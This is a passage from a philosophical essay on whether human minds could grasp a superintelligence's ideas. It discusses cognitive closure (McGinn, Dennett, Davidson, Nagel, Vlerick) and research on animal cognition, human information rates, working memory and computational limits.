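Other researchers disputed this as soon as the article appeared. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie replied that language accounts for much of the difference, since chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" did better at comparing relations. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match items by colour, shape or number, and the crows then matched pairs by their relations without further training. The crows could also have succeeded by matching how varied the items in each pair were, so the result does not refute Penn and colleagues, but it makes their proposed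 division harder to test.

*Why language really is not a communication system* agrees with Penn and colleagues that language alone cannot explain the difference. It reports that animals in language experiments have learned about 300 words, roughly as many as a three-year-old child knows. It puts a six-year-old's vocabulary at 6,000 words and an eighteen-year-old's at 200,000. The last figure is several times higher than most estimates, but the gap is very large even without it. Monkeys can learn to sort pictures into categories, but they usually need thousands of trials, while young children often pick up a new concept at once.

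Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) attribute such findings to a difference in degree. In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity*, they argue that evolution increased how much information the human brain can process and share between memory, attention and learning. They think researchers have mistaken the effects of this general increase for a series of special human abilities. But they hold that the increase also produced differences in kind, because a mind needs a certain capacity before it can represent some rules and patterns at all.

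An earlier experiment they ran with Stephen Ferrigno and Samuel Cheyette illustrates the idea. Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) taught people and monkeys to touch brackets on a screen in the orders { } and { [ ] }, then gave them a new combination, the round and square brackets together. A participant who had picked up the nested pattern would answer ( [ ] ), while one who had learned only to open each pair before closing it might answer ( [ ) ]. American adults, adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia and children aged three to five tended to nest the brackets spontaneously, while the monkeys did so only after extra exposure. Nesting requires remembering which brackets are still open, so deeper nesting takes more memory even though the rule is the same.

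The experiment fits a difference in degree, since the monkeys eventually succeeded, but they may have done so without grasping any rule. Arnaud Rey and colleagues argued in 2012 that baboons produce nested sequences because of simple associations and limited memory. Diana Liao and colleagues (2022) found that crows did as well as children on the bracket task and better than monkeys. A crow's brain weighs only about ten grams, so if performance depends on capacity, brain size is a poor guide to capacity.

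An older experiment is harder to explain by capacity alone. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. If humans differed from chimpanzees only in having more capacity, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that a two-year-old's capacity is still growing, but then they would have to explain why it was already enough to put the children ahead on social tasks.

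*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates the information capacity of sequences of marks made by some of the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. The sequences could have carried about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the precursor of Mesopotamian writing, but less than later protocuneiform. This supports Deutsch's belief that people had the minds needed for science long before they developed it. But the calculation gives only an upper limit on how much meaning the marks could have carried, and their actual meaning is unknown.

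Neither theory of human uniqueness settles whether a superintelligence would differ from people in degree or in kind. If Penn and colleagues are right, a new way of representing the world separated people from other animals, and another might separate a superintelligence from people. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, greater capacity gave people new kinds of thought, and a further large increase might do so again. That would support Harris's fear, but Deutsch says people can add capacity too.

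### A human mind in a chimpanzee's brain

Deutsch's guess that nanosurgery could turn a chimpanzee into a person assumes that the animal's hardware is adequate. He later told Patel that surgeons would have to make intricate changes at the level of neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. He objects morally because they would be deliberately creating a person with deficient hardware.

Deutsch told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain "isn't that much smaller than ours", but he told Patel that apes have far less memory than humans. The second description is closer to the truth, since a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the volume of a human's. Deutsch did not think this would matter, because people never use their whole memory at once. While talking to Patel, for example, he was not using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano.

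That is a good argument about storage, but a mind that does one task at a time could manage with less storage and might still need just as much capacity to process information at once. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, chimpanzees lack this capacity, and rewiring a brain of the same size might not give them enough of it. *Evolution of the human brain* likewise stresses that an intelligent system must combine large amounts of information and compare it with many memories in very little time, and that a brain's structure and signalling speed limit how much of this it can do.

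Some evidence from small brains favours Deutsch. People with primary microcephaly, an inherited condition, have unusually small brains, some little larger than a chimpanzee's. They generally have an intellectual disability, but many learn to speak. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species from Indonesia, also had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. These cases suggest that a brain of that size can support language or toolmaking if it has the right organisation, but they don't show whether it could support the invention of a theory.

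Deutsch's account of animals gives another reason to look at programs before hardware. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of briefly making things worse in order to escape. The idea is simple, and he thinks evolution could easily have put it in a dog's genes if dogs had often needed it. This is plausible for individual tricks, but it doesn't show that the ability to invent them would fit into a dog's brain.

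The guess would seem much weaker if forming explanations turned out to require handling more information at once than any arrangement of a chimpanzee's neurons could. If scientists could one day simulate a human brain, they could test this by shrinking the simulation to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, reorganising it as well as they could, and checking whether it could still learn a new theory. By Deutsch's standards, that experiment might be as immoral as the surgery.

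Deutsch could lose this bet and keep the rest of his theory by making an exception for chimpanzees, as he already does for badly damaged human brains. But the threshold for being a person would then depend partly on hardware, and some ideas might need more hardware than a human brain has. Deutsch would still say that people could add the missing hardware, but they would then be like the chimpanzee in his example, which needs surgery before any lesson can help it.

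## Cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn would call a chimpanzee "cognitively closed" to an idea if no lesson could teach it that idea without surgery first. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) used cognitive closure to explain why philosophers have made so little progress on consciousness. He and the other defenders of cognitive closure wrote about the limits of human minds in general and said very little about machines. If their arguments work, there are some truths people cannot grasp, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence could grasp them.

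### McGinn's definition

According to McGinn, a type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and to a theory T exactly when they cannot extend to an understanding of T.

The definition covers types of mind, so one person's failure to learn something is not closure. Deutsch's friend who will never speak Mandarin is not closed to it, since other minds of his type learn it. A mind's concept-forming procedures are the ways it gets new concepts, such as perceiving things or combining ideas it already has. Aristotle had no concept of a gene, but his mind presumably worked in much the same way as the minds that later came up with one, so he was not closed to genes. "Cannot" means "cannot even in principle". The definition leaves "grasp" and "understanding" undefined, and some critics think that McGinn's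 argument relies on using these words in two senses.

A mind can be closed to something real. Ultraviolet light exists although human eyes cannot see it, and electrons exist although monkeys presumably cannot conceive of them. McGinn expects each species to have its own limits, so a monkey may grasp something that a rat cannot, and a person may grasp something that a monkey cannot.

Cognitive closure has to result from the way we think, so a limit imposed by our location does not count as closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe. An alien in our part of space could not either, however intelligent it was.

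A mind might also be closed to the solution of a problem it can recognise. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume believed that all human ideas are ultimately copies of things people have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that a mind could work this way. Such a mind could watch salt dissolve in water and wonder where the salt had gone, but it could not understand any explanation that depended on atoms, because it could never represent them.

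McGinn believes people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experiences, because otherwise the connection would be a miracle. People could look for this property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals pain but not how pain depends on neurons. Studying the brain relies on perception, which presents things in space. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) explains that McGinn thinks nothing laid out in space could account for an experience. He also thinks scientists would never need to infer the missing property from observations of the brain, because physical causes are enough to explain physical observations.

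The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought McGinn had given up without looking for an answer. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) observed that cognitive scientists already describe the brain as if it were running software. He considered this an example of the level of description between experiences and neurons that McGinn had said was probably out of reach. Many philosophers doubt that describing the brain as software explains experience either. But even if all the concepts people have tried fail, that would not prove McGinn's claim, which is meant to cover every concept humans could ever form.

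### From monkeys to people

A more general argument for closure does not depend on consciousness:

1. The minds of other animals are closed to some truths.
2. Human minds are also organs that evolved, with their own strengths and blind spots.
3. So human minds are probably closed to some truths too.

Arguments from analogy vary in strength. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares this one to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in having sunlight and moons. Reid gave a reason to take the idea seriously, though he had not shown that such life existed. McGinn (1989) also drew a fairly modest conclusion, that nothing guarantees people access to every truth and that they should not expect it. McGinn (1993) conceded that his hypothesis does not allow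 the kind of proof people would naturally ask for.

He goes further in *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, claiming that closure follows from the basic laws of biology. Organisms have to economise, so they don't grow hearts that can pump up tyres or brains that can answer every conceivable question. But understanding quantum physics didn't help our ancestors survive either, and people discovered it anyway. An ability that evolved for a few purposes can have many others, much as signs for the sounds of a few foreign names turned out to be enough to write every word. The need to economise is a reason to suspect that people have blind spots, but doesn't prove that they do.

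The American philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness, without relying on a comparison with animals. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) reconstructs his argument from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Every mind has some built-in structure, without which it could not learn. Fodor found it hard to see how a mind could have such a structure without limits on the beliefs it can form, and he assumed that these limits would exclude some important truths. He also thought that people are born with all their basic concepts and can only combine them, so science might need a concept that nobody has. Dennett mocked this theory of innate concepts because it implies that Aristotle had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it.

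Fodor's argument applies to any mind with a structure, which would include a superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence would also have blind spots, though not necessarily the same ones people have.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. The mechanism of heredity, for example, was a problem rather than a mystery even before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Chomsky attributes science to an inborn faculty like the one that he thinks lets children learn languages. Children pick up any human language easily, but he thinks they could not pick up one whose grammar broke certain universal rules. Vlerick extends the comparison to alien scientists, the nearest thing to a superintelligence in this debate, who might have a different faculty and form theories that people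 could not. Chomsky does not think that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, so his distinction does not identify any question that people should stop trying to answer.

Fodor was less sure than McGinn that such a mystery could be harmless. In his 1991 review of *The Problem of Consciousness* for the London Review of Books, he asked how having no explanation of consciousness would differ from having one that only God could understand. McGinn replied in a letter that something people cannot explain may still be natural. Deutsch and Rees disagree about much the same point. But a superintelligence could give people evidence that its explanation existed, even if they could not follow it. If it cured one disease after another using a theory that baffled every biologist, few people would conclude that there was nothing to understand.

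### Davidson and Nagel

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a scheme of thought nobody could translate into ours makes no sense. He asked how anyone could tell that such a scheme existed. Suppose visitors from space make noises at one another. To interpret the noises, we have to work out what the visitors mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can make progress only by assuming that they are right about most things. If they make a particular noise whenever it rains, for example, it may mean that it is raining. If every such guess failed, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking at all. Davidson also doubted that anyone could make sense of an untranslatable theory being true.

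Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people whose mental age stays at nine. They can talk and argue, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. If they were the only people in the world, one of them could repeat Davidson's argument and conclude that there were no truths beyond their understanding. This would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations would still be true. Nagel thinks there could be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond these people, and that Davidson's argument would lead us to make the same mistake.

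The example tests a form of reasoning, so such people need not exist. If the argument could lead them to a false conclusion, we cannot rely on it either. Davidson's defenders can answer that he mainly targeted schemes that nobody could translate at all, whereas ordinary adults and people with a mental age of nine could translate most of what they said to each other. He argued that when only part of a translation fails, there is no clear way to tell whether the speakers have different concepts or just different beliefs.

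This answer protects Davidson's argument but makes it less relevant to superintelligence. People could probably discuss the weather with a machine they had built. The worrying part of its thought would be whatever they could not translate, which would include Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts. Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that we could recognise a wholly alien mind as a mind, but a superintelligence could share nearly all our concepts and still have a few that we could never learn. Deutsch would probably reject Nagel's example. Nagel stipulates that the people in it cannot learn physics, but Deutsch would expect anyone who can argue about translation to be able to learn it eventually.

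### Understanding the question but not the answer

Dennett accepts that some things may always defy human understanding, but he does not think monkeys are evidence for this. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it is not baffled by them. People do understand the questions they ask about consciousness. Dennett challenged McGinn to find a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

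The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that questions and answers are logically connected. As Bevandić explains, Kriegel thought that anyone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" must know what would count as an answer. "150 pounds" would count even if it were wrong, but "yes" would not. By the same reasoning, people who understand the problem of consciousness must be able to conceive of a possible solution, and those who cannot conceive of one do not understand the problem well enough to declare it insoluble.

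In a separate reply to Kriegel, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioglu challenges this connection. His examples, which Bevandić describes, include a child who asks where something is and can understand the question even if some possible answers involve the theory of relativity. Similarly, someone who can count only to ten could understand the question about John's weight. A person may know roughly what kind of answer to expect and still be unable to understand the correct one. For example, one of Nagel's people could ask why a compass needle points north and expect to hear about some sort of force.

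Demircioglu also defends the analogy with animals by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. In linguistic closure, an animal cannot grasp something because it cannot understand the relevant questions. In non-linguistic closure, its ability to understand questions is irrelevant. For instance, a colour-blind animal cannot see red, and asking questions about red would not help it, since animals that do see red don't need to ask any. People resemble animals in relevant ways, so they might also be closed to some properties, even if they can understand questions about everything.

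This rescues the analogy, but the color example concerns perception, and people have found ways around many perceptual limits. They cannot see ultraviolet light, yet physicists have an excellent theory of it, and a color-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of red light. Perceptual closure could keep people from knowing what an experience is like, but it gives little reason to expect that any explanation is beyond them.

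McGinn instead answers, in *Interrogative Closure*, that people may lack the concepts to ask some questions. They would then be no more baffled by what they were missing than a monkey is by electrons. Demircioglu is willing to grant that people can ask about anything, because understanding a question takes little knowledge of its subject. Someone who knows no physics can still understand the question "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, likewise holds that a person can refer to a bat's experience without any concept of what it is like.

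If a superintelligence used a word that nobody could translate, people could ask what the word meant, but they would understand their question only in the sense that they knew whose word it was. Dennett's contrast between people and monkeys would still be true, but it would give little reason to expect that people could understand the answer.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. Someone who is representationally closed to a property cannot have a true theory of it. Someone who is psychologically closed to a theory can never find it intuitive or feel that they have grasped it. Combining the two gives four possible situations.

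| Can people have the true theory? | Do they find a theory intuitive? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics |
| No | Yes, but it is false | A mistaken theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No, and the true one would baffle them if they were given it | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

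Whether a theory makes sense to people is poor evidence of whether it is true. A student can thoroughly understand Ptolemy's false theory that the planets and the Sun go round the Earth. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that it once seemed absurd that microscopic organisms could kill people, or that solid objects were mostly empty space. They argue that McGinn's evidence, such as his head spinning when he thinks about consciousness, shows at most that people are psychologically closed to the answer.

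Vlerick and Boudry are right that bewilderment proves little, but McGinn does not rely on it alone. He also makes a claim about the source of concepts, that neither introspection nor perception can lead to the missing one. If that is true, people could not form the correct theory, however they felt about it. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds can understand everything.

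To have a theory, in their sense, a person must have a coherent network of claims that fits the relevant facts. Owning a copy of the theory is not enough, so having the rulebook on his shelf does not give the man in Searle's room such a network.

### Minds with help

Vlerick raises two objections to inferring that a mind is closed because it is limited. One is that a mind that cannot represent something in a particular way may still be able to represent it in another. He imagines one creature that locates a point by its coordinates and another that divides space into smaller and smaller squares. Neither can use the other's method, but both can locate any point with equal precision. Similarly, people might be unable to think as a superintelligence does but still be able to represent everything it knows.

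That is possible, but the example works because both methods cover the same space. If the second creature could not divide a square more than ten times, it would miss distinctions that the first could make. Nobody knows whether human ways of representing the world have a similar limit.

Vlerick also accuses Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn of judging human understanding by what an unassisted mind can do. McGinn compared some intellectual feats to flying, which he said people should not even attempt. Vlerick replies that people cannot fly by flapping their arms, but they do fly in aeroplanes. They similarly extend their minds by cooperating with other people, writing things down and using mathematics and instruments. Immanuel Kant thought that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein conceived of them differently with the help of mathematics.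 Vlerick argues that proving closure would require showing that no possible aid could overcome the mind's limits.

Aeroplanes also show the weakness of this reply. Most passengers who fly to Rome rely on the pilot and don't know how to fly, and a shopper who uses a calculator gets the right total without doing any arithmetic. Mathematical notation is different, since physicists read it and think with it. If a superintelligence counted as an aid, a person with access to one could answer any question it could. By definition, that person would no longer be closed to any of those answers, but might still understand none of them.

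The standard of proof that Vlerick sets is also very hard to meet, because nobody can list all the aids that people may invent. He admits that some aspects of the world may be beyond us, and concludes only that our biological limits do not prove it. *The end of inquiry?* raises the possibility that science will gradually get bogged down rather than stop abruptly. In that case, there might never be a definite point at which people had reached the limit of their understanding.

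### The test of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a good test of these distinctions because people use it successfully, yet many still find it baffling. In one standard experiment, a single photon, or particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror, which lets half the light through and reflects the rest. The two possible routes meet at a second half-silvered mirror, and the photon leaves by one of two exits.

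To predict which one, a physicist gives each route a number called an amplitude. Passing through a half-silvered mirror multiplies the amplitude by 1/√2, and reflection multiplies it by i/√2, where i is the square root of −1. The physicist adds the amplitudes of the routes to each exit and squares the size of the total to get the probability. (Ordinary mirrors along the way affect both routes equally, so the physicist can ignore them.)

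| | Amplitude of route A | Amplitude of route B | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0% |
| Exit 2 | i/2 | i/2 | i | 100% |

When both routes are open, every photon leaves by exit 2. If someone blocks route B, the block stops half the photons. Only the amplitudes for route A remain, so each photon has a 25 per cent chance of leaving by exit 2 and a 25 per cent chance of leaving by exit 1, which no photon reached before.

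A student can learn to do this quantum mechanical calculation in an afternoon, and engineers use the same theory to design lasers. Yet Dennett reports that Richard Feynman, who probably understood quantum mechanics as well as anyone, said nobody understood it. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that if the theory is broadly true, people are not representationally closed to what it describes. They can calculate how particles behave even if they never find it intuitive that one particle can be in two places at once.

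Physicists disagree about what the amplitudes describe, which makes the example less clear-cut. Deutsch thinks they describe events in many parallel universes, while others regard them only as tools for making predictions. By Deutsch's standard, someone who could calculate the probabilities but had no idea what was happening between the mirrors would have predictions without an explanation. Unless people already have an acceptable account of what quantum mechanics is about, it does not show that they can have a true theory without finding it intuitive.

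It also isn't clear that people are psychologically closed to quantum mechanics. A student who has worked through a few of these experiments can see that one route to exit 1 involves two reflections, which reverse the sign of its amplitude, so the two routes cancel. This is close to de Regt's idea of intelligibility, since the student can see the result without doing the whole calculation. Intuitions can change with practice, and nobody has shown that they must stop changing before quantum mechanics feels as natural as the idea that the Earth moves.

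The history of quantum mechanics supports Vlerick's point about aids. Physicists could hardly have discovered the theory without written mathematics and laboratory instruments, and anyone judging humanity by its unassisted minds would have predicted that they never would. But physicists developed the theory themselves and connected it to older ideas as they went. A superintelligence might present a finished theory without such connections, so human success with quantum mechanics is only modest evidence that people could understand such a theory.

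### What closure to a superintelligence would require

Showing that people are closed to some of a superintelligence's thoughts requires first showing that the superintelligence could reach a truth that people could not. The arguments for closure do not show this. A truth beyond human minds might also be beyond every machine that people could build, and a machine that learned from human writing might inherit some human blind spots.

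The superintelligence would also have to be unable to explain its idea in terms that people could use. The failure of human teachers would not be enough to show this, because the superintelligence might be a far better teacher than any human has ever had. No aid could be capable of helping people grasp the idea, unless it did the understanding for them. The idea would also have to matter, since people who never learned what it was like to be a bat or a machine might still understand all the physics of bats and machines.

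Explanatory universality would rule out closure of this kind, because people could then understand any explanation that another mind could, but computational universality would not rule it out. A mind that worked as Hume believed could see marks on paper and follow rules for changing them, so with enough paper it would be a universal computer. It could even simulate atoms. But by McGinn's description it could never form the concept of an atom, so it would be closed to the theory whose consequences it was calculating. Deutsch could reply that a mind capable of following such rules could also guess that atoms exist. That may be true, but it is a claim about explaining and does not follow from the mind's ability to compute.

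Computational universality does refute a weak form of representational closure, in which having a theory only means being able to write it down and compute its predictions. Any theory that a superintelligence could state would take a finite number of symbols, so Turing's clerk could copy them and compute whatever the superintelligence could compute from them. In a sense, he could even find the theory without its help. Demircioglu quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a library of every possible book, one of which must contain the best short statement in English of the solution to the problem of free will. The clerk could write out all the books of a given length, but he would not recognise the right one.

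Computational universality does not refute representational closure in the stronger sense that Vlerick and Boudry intend, because the clerk has no coherent set of claims about the world and does not know what his symbols refer to. It does not refute psychological closure either, because people may be able to compute a theory's consequences without ever finding the theory intuitive.

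## Limits of speed, memory and complexity

Turing's clerk could compute whatever a superintelligence could, but he might need a very long time. If Deutsch is right, only a shortage of resources like time limits what people can understand. Whether that is a minor limit depends on how much time and other resources understanding would take, and how much people have.

A clerk who performs one operation a second, day and night, completes about 2.5 billion operations in 80 years. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second does the same work in 2.5 microseconds. The clerk would need about 32 million years to follow one second of the machine's work step by step. If all eight billion people on Earth helped and the work divided perfectly among them, they would finish in about a day and a half. But many steps in a real program depend on the result of the previous step, so most of the helpers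 would spend their time waiting.

The machine in this example may be no more powerful than a person. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), estimates of the computation in one human brain range from 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second, with no agreed figure. Even on the lowest estimate, retracing one second of a friend's brain activity by hand would take at least 32 million years, yet friends often understand each other at once. So the calculation rules out only copying a superintelligence's steps, which Deutsch never proposed. To learn its ideas at a higher level, people would have to take in an explanation and hold its parts in mind together. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how well people do both.

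### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

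People are also slow at taking in information, so slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a competitor has to take in 65 bits. A recent record holder took them in within 5.5 seconds, at about 12 bits a second. Memory champions achieve similar rates. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at about 5 bits a second, and another memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds, at about 18 bits a second. The highest rates that Zheng and Meister list are for reading (28 to 45 bits a second) and recognising objects (30 to 50). By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

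The figure depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one study that counted sounds and put speech at about 39 bits a second, and another that counted words and put it at about 13. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a more basic objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. They think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Following an explanation is a conscious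 task, so the objection makes little difference here.

In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interviewer asked Deutsch whether a similar figure, 50 bits a second, limits human thinking. Deutsch doubted that the rate was so low, because brain processes run partly in parallel, but he agreed that it is far below a billion. He said that people don't need to check every option, because they work from understanding. A chess computer considers billions of possibilities, while a human player considers a few hundred.

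He is right that the number of bits is a poor measure of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. A mathematician who works for a year on whether a conjecture is true, and concludes that it is, has removed at most one bit of uncertainty. The rate is a much better measure of how fast people can take in new material. At 10 bits a second, someone would need about 2,500 years to fill the hundred gigabytes that Deutsch supposed a brain might hold, and 25,000 years to absorb a terabyte with nothing predictable in it. The alien's pupils would not live long enough to fill the storage they already have, so an empty implant would not help them much.

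### How much a brain can hold

Estimates of the brain's storage differ by a factor of more than a million, mainly because they measure different things. Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit by multiplying roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits for the strength of each. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) assumes several times as many synapses and gets a higher limit. Both calculations treat every combination of connections as a working brain, which is certainly false.

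Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information could ever get into a brain. They allow 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and less than 4 gigabytes for a century of learning at 10 bits a second without sleep. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used tests of how much people remembered of what they had read, seen and heard to estimate that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime.

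| What the estimate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Synapses, with the higher count | 350 terabytes |
| Synapses, with the lower count | 50 terabytes |
| The genome and a century of learning | Under 5 gigabytes |
| What people remember in tests | About 0.1 gigabytes |

Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much to the lower estimates. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The experience reorganised part of the visual cortex, but the fact that most lines in the kittens' world were close to vertical amounts to only about two bits. If Zheng and Meister are right, a brain can store thousands of times more than it can learn in a lifetime, which supports Deutsch's view that storage is not what holds people back.

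### Four variables at once

Working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once, is much smaller. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, give or take two. Later researchers put the limit closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

Understanding a theory also requires relating the items to one another. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested this with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If a fertiliser helps tomatoes more than beans, for example, the interaction is two-way. If that difference is larger in clay than in sand, the interaction is three-way, and if the effect of the soil also depends on rainfall, it is four-way. Halford and colleagues showed bar charts of such interactions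 to people experienced in interpreting them and asked what the charts meant. The participants had to consider all the variables together, so they could not easily break a problem into simpler ones. They were markedly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four related variables together.

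The result comes from one kind of task, and practice with other materials might give a somewhat different number. But it identifies a limit other than storage and reading speed. A statistician can run software on a five-way interaction, confirm that it exists and use it to make forecasts. Even with the complete interaction written out in front of her, she may be unable to see how its parts fit together. If a superintelligence had a much more important theory in which 20 variables all depended on one another at once, people could be in the same position, able to confirm and use the theory but not to see how its parts fit together.

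### Different classes of automata

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses limits like these to argue that people will never understand some of what a superintelligence does. He compares people to finite automata, which fail at tasks such as matching brackets, and superintelligences to more powerful machines. His reason is that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a computer might hold a trillion. He concludes that people and superintelligences are not in the same class of automata in practice, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are".

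That concession weakens the comparison. Even with infinite time, a finite automaton could not match brackets nested to any depth, because it lacks the memory to count them. If people lack only time, they are in the same computational class as the superintelligence and are just slower. The superintelligence is not in a higher class either, since its memory is also finite. A person who can keep track of seven open brackets loses count at the eighth, and a computer that can keep track of a trillion loses count at the next one. The person can continue past the eighth by writing the count down.

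Yampolskiy also gives the example of a bank's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that might have changed the decision, while the applicant learns nothing from a list of all hundred with their weights. He is probably right that some decisions have no explanation that is both short and completely accurate. But few explanations that people accept are completely accurate. A doctor who attributes a fever to an infection leaves out almost everything that happened in the patient's body, and the patient still understands why he was ill.

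He also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of possible states, some minds must have too many states for any human to understand fully. By that standard, a mind with no spare states could not fully understand even itself, and neither could a superintelligence. But engineers understand laptops without keeping every possible state of a laptop in mind.

Two years later, Yampolskiy (2021) gives a more concrete version in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. He suggests estimating how fast people process information, then finding a task that a computer could learn in seconds but no person could learn in 120 years. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept could absorb about 5 gigabytes in 120 years, so memorising 6 gigabytes of random digits would qualify. This is a real limit, although random digits contain nothing to explain.

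One of the examples he quotes, from Yann LeCun, is about a different kind of learning. LeCun imagines cutting the million fibres of a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random order. He thinks the child would never see properly, because the visual cortex depends on neighbouring fibres staying together. The new order contains about 18 million bits, which a person could learn in three weeks at 10 bits a second, so the obstacle is how the cortex learns, not how much it can learn. An adult given the list of connections could understand exactly what had gone wrong but still be unable to see.

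### Does a practical limit answer a claim made in principle?

Strictly speaking, Yampolskiy's argument does not contradict Deutsch's claim, which assumes enough time and memory. Yampolskiy says that people will not have enough. His argument is relevant to Harris's question, which was about people as they are now, and to any decision with a deadline.

The line between the two kinds of limit is not always clear, because what is possible in principle depends on the laws of physics, which restrict computation. Seth Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. No mind could have completed a task that needs 10^130 operations by now. Some smaller tasks are feasible for a machine but not for a person. The computer at the start of this section would do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a century.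 The clerk would need 10^17 years to do as many, roughly a thousand times as long as astronomers expect stars to shine.

Deutsch would give the clerk a computer to do the operations, but the clerk would still need an explanation short enough to take in and simple enough to hold in mind all at once. Yampolskiy has not shown that important ideas lack such explanations, and Deutsch only assumes that they always exist.

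### When extra speed hardly helps

Speed gives a superintelligence an enormous advantage in some tasks and little in others. Suppose only one combination of on-off switches opens a lock, and there are no clues to which one. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations to try. The work grows more slowly when filling in a square grid one cell at a time, since doubling the length of the sides only quadruples the number of cells.

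| Worker | Steps available | Switches it can fully test | Cells along each side of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for 80 years | 2.5 × 10^9 | 31 | 50,000 |
| The 10^15 machine, for 80 years | 2.5 × 10^24 | 81 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| A machine a million times faster | 2.5 × 10^30 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| The universe since it began | 10^120 | 398 | 10^60 |

The machine is a million billion times faster than the person, but it can handle fewer than three times as many switches. Making it another million times faster adds 19 more. Even an ordinary computer made of everything in the universe could not have tested a lock with 400 switches in the time since the universe began. A quantum computer could handle roughly twice as many switches in the same number of steps, but the steps needed would still grow exponentially with the number of switches. A superintelligence would therefore face almost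 the same limit as a person in any task that really requires trying every possibility.

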